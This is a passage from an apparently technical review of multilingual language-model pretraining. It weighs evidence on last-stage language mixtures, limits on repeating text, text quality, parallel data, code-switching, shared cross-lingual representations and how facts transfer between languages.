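| Code and mathematics together | 16.9% | 8% | 8% |

Boizard and colleagues scored the models on XNLI and on MIRACL, a test of finding the documents that answer a query. Results improved overall as the mixture became more balanced, then got worse when it came close to equal shares. They show this only as curves, without numbers, so the sizes of the gain and the loss are unclear. They used 26% English in the final annealing stage.

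The improvement is hard to interpret because the cut to 26% English also halved code and mathematics. In separate trials, reducing code and mathematics raised XNLI scores and lowered MIRACL scores, so some of the XNLI gain may not come from the change in language shares. The step from 26% to 17% English changed only those shares, so the decline is better evidence of their effect. Repetition probably didn't cause the decline, since the model had not seen the annealing documents in pretraining.

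A larger problem with using this result to decide how far to tilt is that the team scored these trials only on European languages. For these two tests, that means English, French and Spanish, plus German on XNLI. French, German and Spanish had almost the same share in all three mixtures, and English lost share. The nine languages whose shares grew most, such as Dutch, Polish, Hindi and Arabic, didn't count towards the scores. The trials therefore show only what the tilt did to large languages, and Hindi could have kept improving at 17% English or less.

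### EuroLLM's trials

Martins and colleagues chose the mixture for EuroLLM-9B's second stage by comparing three candidates on their earlier 1.7-billion-parameter model, using 80 billion tokens instead of the full 400 billion.

| English | Code and mathematics | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 7% | 45% |
| 40% | 15% | 45% |
| 32.5% | 7% | 60.5% |

The mixture with 32.5% English scored slightly lower than the others on ARC Challenge, but higher on Hellaswag and higher by a wider margin on MMLU. The scores are averages over 11 EU languages, and the paper again shows them only in graphs.

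Comparing the top and bottom rows gives a fairly clean test of language shares, because code and mathematics stayed at 7% in every mixture and text from higher-quality sources, such as Wikipedia and books, stayed at 34%. But some of those sources exist only in English, so the make-up of that 34% may have changed as the English share fell. The average also includes English and leaves out the smallest EU languages, such as Irish, Maltese and Latvian. The lowest English share tried was 32.5%, so the trial doesn't show how much further English could be cut before the cuts started to do harm.

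For the last 40 billion tokens, Martins and colleagues tested mixtures on the 9-billion-parameter model itself. One had 9.5% code and mathematics, 30% English and 60.5% other languages. Two others raised code and mathematics to 23% at the expense of the non-English languages, and one of these also cut translation pairs to 2%. This last mixture matched or slightly outperformed the others on the same three benchmarks, so they used it.

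None of the three benchmarks tests mathematics or coding, so the trial doesn't show whether the change improved reasoning as intended. It shows only that cutting the other languages' share by about a quarter for 40 billion tokens did not visibly lower the averages. Practice with the test format could still have hidden a small loss in the languages themselves, because the material for this stage included about 1.7 million synthetic samples, some of them multiple-choice questions, the format used in ARC Challenge and MMLU.

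### What a flatter mixture costs the large languages

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) gives figures for this trade-off, though for whole runs rather than a last stage. The paper describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 12 languages, with an emphasis on Russian. Its developers trained test models on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia text with four sampling rules. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) for four of the seven languages they report.

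| Sampling rule | English | Russian | Bulgarian | Lowest-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 1 | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| Exponent of 0.7 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| Exponent of 0.3 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, up to six epochs | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.7 reduced perplexity by 8% in the lowest-resource language and raised it by about 1% in English. Lowering it further to 0.3 reduced perplexity in the lowest-resource language by another 9% but raised it in English by another 13%. The steeper tilt therefore harmed English much more for a similar gain in the lowest-resource language, which fits the pattern in EuroBERT's trials. UniMax did badly at both ends of the resource range, unlike in Chung and colleagues' experiments, and the paper doesn't explain why. Gamayun's developers cared most about English and Russian,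 so they kept the natural distribution.

A last stage should cost the large languages less than these figures suggest, because the model has already learned them by then.

### How many times the same text stays useful

The supply of text sets another limit. If a developer decides on a maximum number of epochs for a language, the highest share it can have in the last stage is

highest final share = (maximum epochs − epochs already used) × supply of text / length of last stage

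The table applies this to three of TildeOpen's languages and a last stage of 500 billion tokens, the length the model's developers used. It assumes that the earlier stages used each language's text once.

| Language | Supply of text | At most 2.5 epochs | At most 5 epochs | At most 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 9.8 billion tokens | 2.9% | 7.8% | 37% |
| Icelandic | 1.7 billion tokens | 0.5% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
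| Irish | 0.3 billion tokens | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

An equal share for each of 34 languages would be 2.9%. Latvian has just enough data to reach that share within 2.5 epochs, while Icelandic would need almost 10 epochs and Irish about 50. For the same number of epochs, a stage one fifth as long would allow shares five times as high, which is a practical reason to keep a steeply tilted stage short.

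The usual guide to how many times text can safely be repeated is a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who repeated a whole training corpus. As Sedova and colleagues summarise it, repeating the data for up to about four epochs worked almost as well as using new text, and worthwhile gains continued to about 16 epochs but had run out by 40. Giving Irish an equal share would mean repeating its text for more than 40 epochs.

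Sedova and colleagues got their best results by repeating scarce text for 15 to 20 epochs while mixing it with plenty of fresh English. They also found that overfitting began at a predictable number of epochs, whatever the share and corpus size. With 50 million tokens of German, the best German share was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million, which trained for longer. Both shares amount to roughly 20 epochs of the German text. A high share therefore need not cause overfitting if the stage is short or the corpus is large.

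But a steep tilt may lower the safe number of epochs, because it leaves less room for that fresh English. For a last stage made up mostly of repeated text in small languages, four epochs is probably a better guide than 20.

Results from other settings vary widely:

- *EstLLM* (2026), on continued pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B, reports no substantial benefit from going through the Estonian text more than once.
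- *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that 3.6 epochs of carefully selected German text beat a single pass over a more varied collection.
- *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites gains from up to 12 epochs of synthetic text in Microsoft's Phi-4.

The amount of text explains some of this variation. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) argues that larger datasets tolerate more repetition, based on a mathematical analysis of a simpler kind of model and on language-model experiments. Sedova and colleagues also found that the best number of epochs rose with the size of the scarce corpus. The smallest languages therefore seem to tolerate repetition least, although they need it most.

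Developers' limits on repeating text are mostly cautious choices. mmBERT's developers aimed for about five epochs. TildeOpen's stopped at 2.5 to save some text for later work, such as training the model on longer documents, although *TildeOpen LLM* notes that Muennighoff and colleagues' findings would have allowed more. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) set a maximum of six epochs for continued pretraining. Finnish got about 1.8 and Estonian 4.5, while Swedish and Persian had enough text that they needed only one.

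Stricter filtering near the end of training leaves less text, so the model starts repeating it sooner. In one of Sedova and colleagues' experiments on English web text, the best 1% of documents came to only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, a model that repeated these documents had a loss of 2.80 on high-quality text, compared with 2.33 for a model trained on a broader selection from the top 10%. A developer who raises both the quality threshold and the share of a small language could easily end up with a worse model than a looser filter would have produced.

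### How much of the larger languages has to stay

There is no established minimum share for English or other large languages. Most available figures come from continued pretraining, where the mixture usually changes more abruptly than in a last stage. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) reports keeping 25% English when adding Hebrew, to limit forgetting and to help the model apply reasoning it had learned in English. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives 40% English for a similar Hebrew project. *Krutrim LLM* (2025), on a model for Indian languages, suggests starting with 25% of the original data and adjusting the figure based on how much the model forgets. These are design choices rather than measured minimums. Elhady and colleagues used 20% English, which seemed to matter for learning the new language only in the first 1,000 steps.

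In two tests, English made up about 20% or less of the last stage. EuroBERT's results got worse at 17% English. In the Jais 2 trials, raising Arabic to 80% left at most 20% for English and lowered the English score by only half a point. Keeping English at about a quarter of the tokens seems reasonable, though a developer who cares mainly about the smaller languages might accept less.

Keeping English does not necessarily protect the other languages. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) shows this risk in models fine-tuned to translate African languages. Without any Asian or European languages in the training data, scores on one automatic measure of translation quality fell by 95.1% for Asian languages and 81.0% for European ones. Adding translation pairs in those languages reduced the drops to 16.8% and 6.7%, and the African languages still gained almost as much as before.

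*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that forgetting was slight after fine-tuning on 12,000 sentences per language pair and severe after 1.2 million. Larger models also forgot less. Fine-tuning for translation is narrower than pretraining, so the losses in pretraining will differ in size. Still, the results suggest that a tilted stage is safer when it is short, and that the stage should include some text in every language the model needs to retain. In a mixture of dozens of languages, mid-sized ones such as Finnish or Greek could lose out if a developer protects only English's share and raises only the shares of the smallest languages.

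### Better text can have a larger effect than a larger share

Better text helps even when the language shares stay fixed. In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, DatologyAI trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each, half English and half one of 13 other languages. For each language pair, it compared ordinary web text in both languages, improved text in English only, and improved text in both. The improvements included filtering, selecting documents by their content, and rewriting some of them with a language model.

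Improving only the English half raised scores in the other language by 3.9% on average, relative to the version with ordinary text. Scores rose in all of the 13 languages except Bengali. Languages less similar to English generally gained less. The gain was 8.6% for Spanish, French and German but 3.9% for Hindi and Arabic. Improving both halves raised scores by 16.9%, which the main text presents as the overall gain, though the abstract says "up to" 16.9%. Improving the text in the other language also raised English scores by 1.2% on average.

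DatologyAI has a commercial interest in this result. Its models also trained on the improved text for the whole run, so using that text only in a short last stage would probably bring smaller gains. Even so, the contrast with Jais 2 is large, since nearly tripling the Arabic share in the last 10% of its training raised its Arabic score by only about 1% in relative terms. If a developer changes text quality and language shares together, quality could easily account for most of the gain.

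The benefit of translated text also depends on which originals are translated. For Hindi, Bengali and Arabic, DatologyAI added machine translations of English web pages to the ordinary text. Translating random pages helped only marginally, while translating pages with high quality scores raised performance by 5.1%. When a stage adds translated textbooks, as EuroLLM-9B's last one did, part of its effect may come from the choice of English originals.

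Which text is better depends on the task. When Boizard and colleagues annealed EuroBERT on only the documents with the highest educational scores, it did worse than when they mixed the top two levels. Their filter would have rejected nearly all the sentences in XNLI, which are short and everyday.

Poor text may also do harm beyond its own language. Gamayun's developers combined the same English text with growing amounts of Russian or Chinese from mC4. Extra Russian steadily lowered the Russian loss. Beyond a certain point, extra Chinese hardly lowered the Chinese loss, yet it harmed English more than extra Russian did. They conclude that poor text makes good text less effective, though they accept that part of the reason could be that Chinese is less similar to English than Russian is. DatologyAI provides stronger evidence, because it compared different text in the same language and found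 that better non-English text helped English. Either way, raising the share of a small language is riskier if its text is mostly badly extracted or mislabelled web pages.

### Tilting the other way

Two projects moved towards English late in training and still report gains in other languages. Gamayun's second stage raised English from about 37% of the tokens to about 70% and cut mC4 web text from 64% to 16%. The resulting model caught up in English with one trained on just over 70% English throughout, and stayed ahead of it in the other languages. The developers credit the balanced first stage with aligning the languages, so that good English text could later benefit all of them.

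The comparison can't establish that. The two-stage model trained on more non-English text in total, which could explain its lead in those languages even if order had no effect. It also switched to better sources at the same time as the language shares changed. Comparing it with a static mixture that had the same total amount of text from each source would have separated these effects.

Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct*, made a more useful comparison with a model covering the 24 official EU languages. After 2.85 trillion tokens, they split the run in two. One copy continued with the original mixture to 3 trillion tokens, and the other trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational English web pages. The FineWeb-Edu copy scored 3% higher on average across languages and benchmarks.

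It is unclear from the paper whether FineWeb-Edu replaced the whole mixture or only its English part. If it replaced everything, the average score across 21 European languages rose while the model trained on 150 billion tokens of text in only one of them, English. The benchmarks were translated tests of knowledge and common sense, which good English text can help with, and they wouldn't show whether the model's Estonian grammar, for example, had got worse.

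### Which comparisons isolate the language shares

Much besides the language shares changes in a last stage, so measuring their effect requires at least two runs that start from the same model and differ only in those shares. The table shows how closely the comparisons meet this standard.

| Comparison | What differed | Does it isolate the shares? |
|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT, 46.3% against 26% English | Language shares, code and mathematics | No |
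| EuroBERT, 26% against 17% English | Language shares | Yes, but with scores only for large languages |
| EuroLLM, 48% against 32.5% English | Language shares, and perhaps the make-up of the higher-quality text | Nearly |
| EuroLLM-9B's last 40 billion tokens | Code and mathematics, language shares, translation pairs | No |
| Jais 2, 28% against 80% Arabic | Arabic, mathematics and other English text | Partly |
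| Teuken, original mixture against FineWeb-Edu | Text quality, and probably language shares | No |
| Gamayun, two stages against one | Order, total text per language, and probably quality | No |
| DatologyAI's language pairs | Text quality | No, it isolates quality |

Akimoto and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues also controlled the text, but in small models and over whole runs.

EuroLLM-9B's scores rose sharply in the second stage, but the rise can't be attributed to the language shares alone, because text quality and the learning rate changed too. In a trial by the developers where the language shares were almost the only difference, the extra non-English text raised scores on two benchmarks and slightly lowered them on a third.

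## When do languages come to share representations, and does the last stage change that?

If a model's Estonian scores rise, it may have learned more from Estonian text, or it may have become better at connecting Estonian words to what it learned from English. Benchmark scores don't separate the two, so some researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token on the way to a prediction. If the activations for the word for "mill" play the same role in Spanish, Polish and English, the languages share a representation of the concept. Researchers call a collection of such representations a shared concept space, and many think it supports cross-lingual transfer.

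### Turning a skirt into a mill

Activation patching is a way to test for a shared space. Researchers run a model on one prompt, record some of its activations, and write them over the activations from a different prompt. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, illustrate it with two words:

1. Have the model translate the word for "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian, and record the activations at the end of the word.
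2. Average the activations over the language pairs.
3. Ask the model to translate *seelik*, the Estonian word for "skirt", into French.
4. Replace the activations for *seelik* with the average, from a middle layer of the network onwards, and read the output.

If the output is *moulin*, the French for "mill", the average must have carried the concept without determining the output language. This requires the source languages to represent "mill" similarly enough that their average still represents it, and the model to be able to produce the French word from that average. Such an output is stronger evidence of shared representations than similar activations alone, because it shows that the model uses those representations.

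The full experiment covered 256 pairs of nouns and 26 checkpoints saved during the training of EuroLLM-1.7B. The input languages were English, Spanish, French, Chinese, Russian, Polish, Estonian, Finnish and Swahili, and the output languages were English, Russian and Chinese. Körner and colleagues compared four conditions:

- **Averaged activations**, from dozens of language pairs that left out English and both languages in the prompt (42 pairs when the prompt asked for French to English, for example).
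- **English copying**, with activations from a prompt that asks the model to repeat an English word.
- **The same language pair**, with activations from a prompt in the same two languages.
- **No patching**, in which the model simply translates "mill" in the ordinary way.

### An early start, and an advantage for large languages

From early in training, the averaged activations produced the right word about as often as ordinary translation, or more often, for most language pairs. The first checkpoint came after roughly 48 billion tokens, about 1% of the run.

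Körner and colleagues conclude from the English condition that separate concept spaces did not strongly precede the shared one. If the model had first built a separate set of concepts for each language and merged them later, activations from English alone should at first have worked much better than the average. They had a small early lead when the output was English, but the average did at least as well when the output was Chinese or Russian.

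Patching helped most with output in English, less with Chinese and least with Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. This is only weak evidence that the share was the reason, because there were just three output languages and they also differ in script and grammar. Accuracy also rose with a language's share in ordinary translation, which covered more languages. The model mostly failed on Welsh and Swahili, which were not in its training data. Cantonese was also missing, but the model translated it fairly well, probably because it is close to Mandarin.

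### What improved in the last tenth of training

EuroLLM-1.7B was trained in two stages, and English fell from 50% of the data to 32.5% in the second, which covered the last 10% of training. Ordinary word translation then improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian, each of which made up about 1% to 3% of the data. Körner and colleagues show this improvement only as curves. The shared representation space was already in place and fairly stable by then, so the last stage may have connected the smaller languages to it more firmly.

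The new language proportions may not be the cause. Earlier in training, most of the parallel data paired other languages with English. The last stage used texts aligned across several languages, and Körner and colleagues suspect that this change helped. High-quality sources such as Wikipedia and books also grew from 9% to 34.4% of the data. Because the test is a translation task, better-chosen translation pairs could also raise the score even if the languages shared concepts no more than before.

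Native speakers then labelled the patched outputs. In the last stage, exact matches with the expected word increased while synonyms stayed about level, which Körner and colleagues take as a sign of more precise alignment.

The labelling also showed that some of the apparent gains from patching were changes in behaviour, which don't necessarily mean the model had learned new words. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model could choose "avocado" without patching, but it chose the expected answer, "attorney", when patched, because averaging over many languages had removed the second meaning, which only a few of them share. The model also copied the French *tour* unchanged into English until patching led it to write "tower".

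These examples compare patched with unpatched output at the same point in training, so they don't explain the rise in the last stage. But they show that a word-translation score can rise for reasons other than better knowledge of a language. The native speakers labelled only patched outputs, so the rise in ordinary translation scores for Finnish or Estonian could include similar effects.

### Other models, and an even earlier phase

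Körner and colleagues repeated the test, with English output only, on two larger models. In Apertus 8B, patching already worked at the first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. It improved little afterwards, even though, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), Apertus's fifth stage added parallel data. OLMo 2 7B was trained on an English corpus that contains other languages only by accident. Its accuracy with averaged activations kept rising during training, and activations from English generally worked better. Sharing therefore seems to develop more slowly when a model sees little text in other languages.

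Studies of BLOOM, a 2022 model for 46 languages, found a more gradual process. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for the 500 neurons (individual units of the network) that best signalled each of 200 concepts in each language. Early in training, these neurons were mostly different for different languages. Later, any two languages shared about a sixth of the 500.

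They also set the neurons for a concept to their typical values and had the model generate text freely. At step 10,000, neurons identified from Spanish text about earthquakes produced Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, the same procedure produced mostly English text about earthquakes. Neurons identified from Swahili text never produced Swahili, so text in a small language may be able to activate shared concepts before the model can readily express those concepts in that language.

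This appears to conflict with the EuroLLM result, possibly because the two studies cover different periods of training. The smaller BLOOM models trained on about 341 billion tokens in roughly 600,000 steps, so step 10,000 corresponds to about 6 billion tokens. By step 100,000, or about 57 billion tokens, concepts had settled into the layers where they would stay. EuroLLM's first checkpoint, at 48 billion tokens, could easily have come after a similar language-specific phase.

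In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) measured how much the neurons that encode grammatical features, such as number and gender, overlap between languages. In a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the overlap grew throughout training. In two smaller BLOOM models, it suddenly fell almost to zero, at step 400,000 in one and step 600,000 in the other. It recovered only in the first. Both models also became worse at English at those points. The researchers note that a fault in the saved files could explain this. Riemenschneider and Frank discarded two checkpoints of the smallest model because they appeared corrupted.

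The overlap is still informative, because language pairs with more of it had better zero-shot transfer from English (correlations of 0.53 to 0.72). *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (Zeng, Han and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that BLOOM's representations of the same meaning in different languages became more alike with further training and in larger models. None of the BLOOM studies tested a change in language shares, so the most direct evidence about a last stage comes from EuroLLM.

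### Should translations come first or last?

Languages come to share representations even without deliberate use of parallel data. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data. By most measures, the finished models aligned the two languages equally well. In one test, the 5% model was ahead for about the first fifth of training, so translations may speed up sharing without changing how much the languages share in the end.

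Translation ability depends much more on parallel data and its timing. Qorib, Li and Ng (*Just Go Parallel*, 2025) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on about 167 billion tokens, of which up to 4.5 billion came from English sentences paired with Indonesian or Chinese translations. The table shows translation scores after five worked examples (higher is better) and average accuracy on English common-sense questions.

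| Placement of the pairs | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | English common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50.4% |
| Throughout, but with the sentences separated | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 50.6% |
| At the start | 25.4 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 7.1 | 36.5% |
| Throughout | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 | 51.3% |
| At the end | 41.5 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 15.2 | 49.1% |

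Placing the pairs at the end worked best for translation and for common-sense questions in Indonesian and Chinese, but slightly lowered performance in English. The translation scores for the model that saw the pairs at the start overstate its final ability, because Qorib and colleagues reported each model's best checkpoint for translation, and this model completely lost its ability to translate once the pairs ran out. That choice of checkpoint probably also explains its low English score, since the checkpoint came so early that the model had seen little other text.

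*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that favours the opposite order. The researchers trained models on English web documents and their machine translations into French or Swahili, either joining each document to its translation or treating the two as unrelated texts. The staged models used one method for 100 billion tokens and the other for 20 billion. The table shows average accuracy on language-understanding tests and translation scores.

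| Method | Understanding, English–French | Translation, English–French | Understanding, English–Swahili | Translation, English–Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate throughout | 47.7% | 19.3 | 49.4% | 9.1 |
| Joined throughout | 46.2% | 14.2 | 48.1% | 12.3 |
| Joined, then separate | 47.8% | 34.0 | 50.1% | 13.2 |
| Separate, then joined | 47.6% | 22.3 | 50.1% | 1.5 |

The results most likely disagree because the models read different text after the translations. In *Just Go Parallel*, the rest of the training text was only 0.19% Indonesian and 0.12% Chinese, so a model given the translation pairs first had almost no later text to help it retain those languages. Huang and colleagues used both languages throughout, so their models could build on what they had learned from the joined documents.

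Their result also doesn't clearly isolate the effect of order. The model that started with joined documents trained on them for 100 billion tokens, and the one that ended with them for only 20 billion, so the amount of joined text differed as well as the timing. Both staged models also had their learning rate raised again and then lowered, while the other two kept their original schedule. This difference could account for part of the staged models' lead, especially in understanding, where the French gain was less than a tenth of a point.

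The last stage is therefore a sensible time to add translations when a model is trained mostly on English. There is less reason to wait if the other languages keep a large share of the data throughout training.

### Mixing languages within a text

Code-switching means changing language within a conversation or a sentence, and developers can imitate it by replacing words or sentences in a training text. This imitation may help where translations are scarce. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. Adding synthetic code-switched text improved transfer more than adding 20 times as much Chinese-only text with natural code-switching.

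*Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (2024) describes a schedule for adapting English-centred models that starts with single foreign words and works up to text entirely in the new language. Rooryck and colleagues used a similar order for their small English, Dutch and Chinese models, moving from mixed words to mixed sentences to ordinary documents. In these models, the mixed text brought the languages' representations closer together, particularly between languages with different scripts, and they stayed closer during the final stage of ordinary text. The models also scored higher than models trained without mixed text.

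This suggests that alignment gained early can survive a later change of data, unlike the translation ability that disappeared in *Just Go Parallel*. But the baseline had no mixed text, so the comparison doesn't show that adding it early is better than adding it late.

The benefit also varies between languages. In *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026), code-switching generally helped English–Dutch models but made English–Chinese ones worse. The best English–Chinese variant restricted where switches could occur, and the researchers suggest using less mixed text early in training for distant languages. Higher similarity between representations, which Rooryck and colleagues found for different scripts, therefore doesn't guarantee better scores.

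### Skills transfer more easily than facts

A model that represents "mill" in the same way in several languages may still fail to recall in Arabic a fact that it learned in English. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured this by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They inserted each fact into the training text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, then tested the finished model with multiple-choice questions. For questions in language A, they fitted

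accuracy = constant + b_A × exposures in A + b_B × exposures in B

and expressed the value of a foreign exposure as b_B / b_A. A value of 100% would mean that it makes no difference which language a fact appears in. The table gives the average of the two directions.

| Set-up | Parameters | Value of a foreign exposure |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
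| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| English and Arabic, with code-switching | 360 million | 2.2% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words mapped to English ones | 360 million | 12.6% |
| English and Russian, with Russian words mapped to English ones | 360 million | 23.3% |

In the smaller English–Arabic model, general language ability carried over between the languages, but facts mostly did not. The model predicted English text slightly better than a model trained only on the English half of its data. But when it had to recall a fact in one language, seeing that fact over a hundred times in the other language helped about as much as seeing it once in the same language.

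The two copies of English differed only in their tokens for each word. Facts still didn't transfer between them (the small negative value is noise), so separate tokens are enough to prevent transfer. Replacing each Arabic word with the token for its English equivalent helped, while code-switching barely did. Changing the mixture in the last stage doesn't change the tokenizer, so it wouldn't remove this obstacle.

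Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) followed such failures through training in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*. They taught tiny models, with about 2 million parameters, facts about people's births and deaths in two artificial languages. The models recalled almost every fact in the language they had learned it in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Accuracy in the other language was high only if the model had developed shared representations early in training. The models that failed went through a phase in which they grouped sentences by language instead of by meaning, and training them for ten times as long didn't help.

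The model was more likely to represent the languages separately if it could easily distinguish them and if the language of a text helped predict the answer. Spanish text, for instance, mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does. Adding parallel facts weakened this clue and improved recall across languages, as did adding other facts that made each answer equally common in both languages. Blum and colleagues did not change the mixture partway through training, but their results suggest that a late change might improve factual recall less than an early one.

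In larger models, some facts do transfer between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed checkpoints of OLMo-7B and found that recall improved early and depended mainly on how often a fact appeared, whatever the language. Transfer from English helped with some rare facts, especially those involving names. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) is closer to the case of a language added late. It continued training an English model on Persian text, after removing every Persian mention of the people and things it tested. The model could retrieve some of the facts about them in Persian, but not most.

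Training on a larger share of a small language late in pretraining is therefore more likely to improve a model's grammar, vocabulary and reading in that language than its recall of facts it has seen only in English. This is an inference, because none of these studies changed the language shares of a multilingual model near the end of training and then tested facts across languages. If it is right, gains in knowledge scores during the last stage probably come more from facts in the added text than from transfer between languages.
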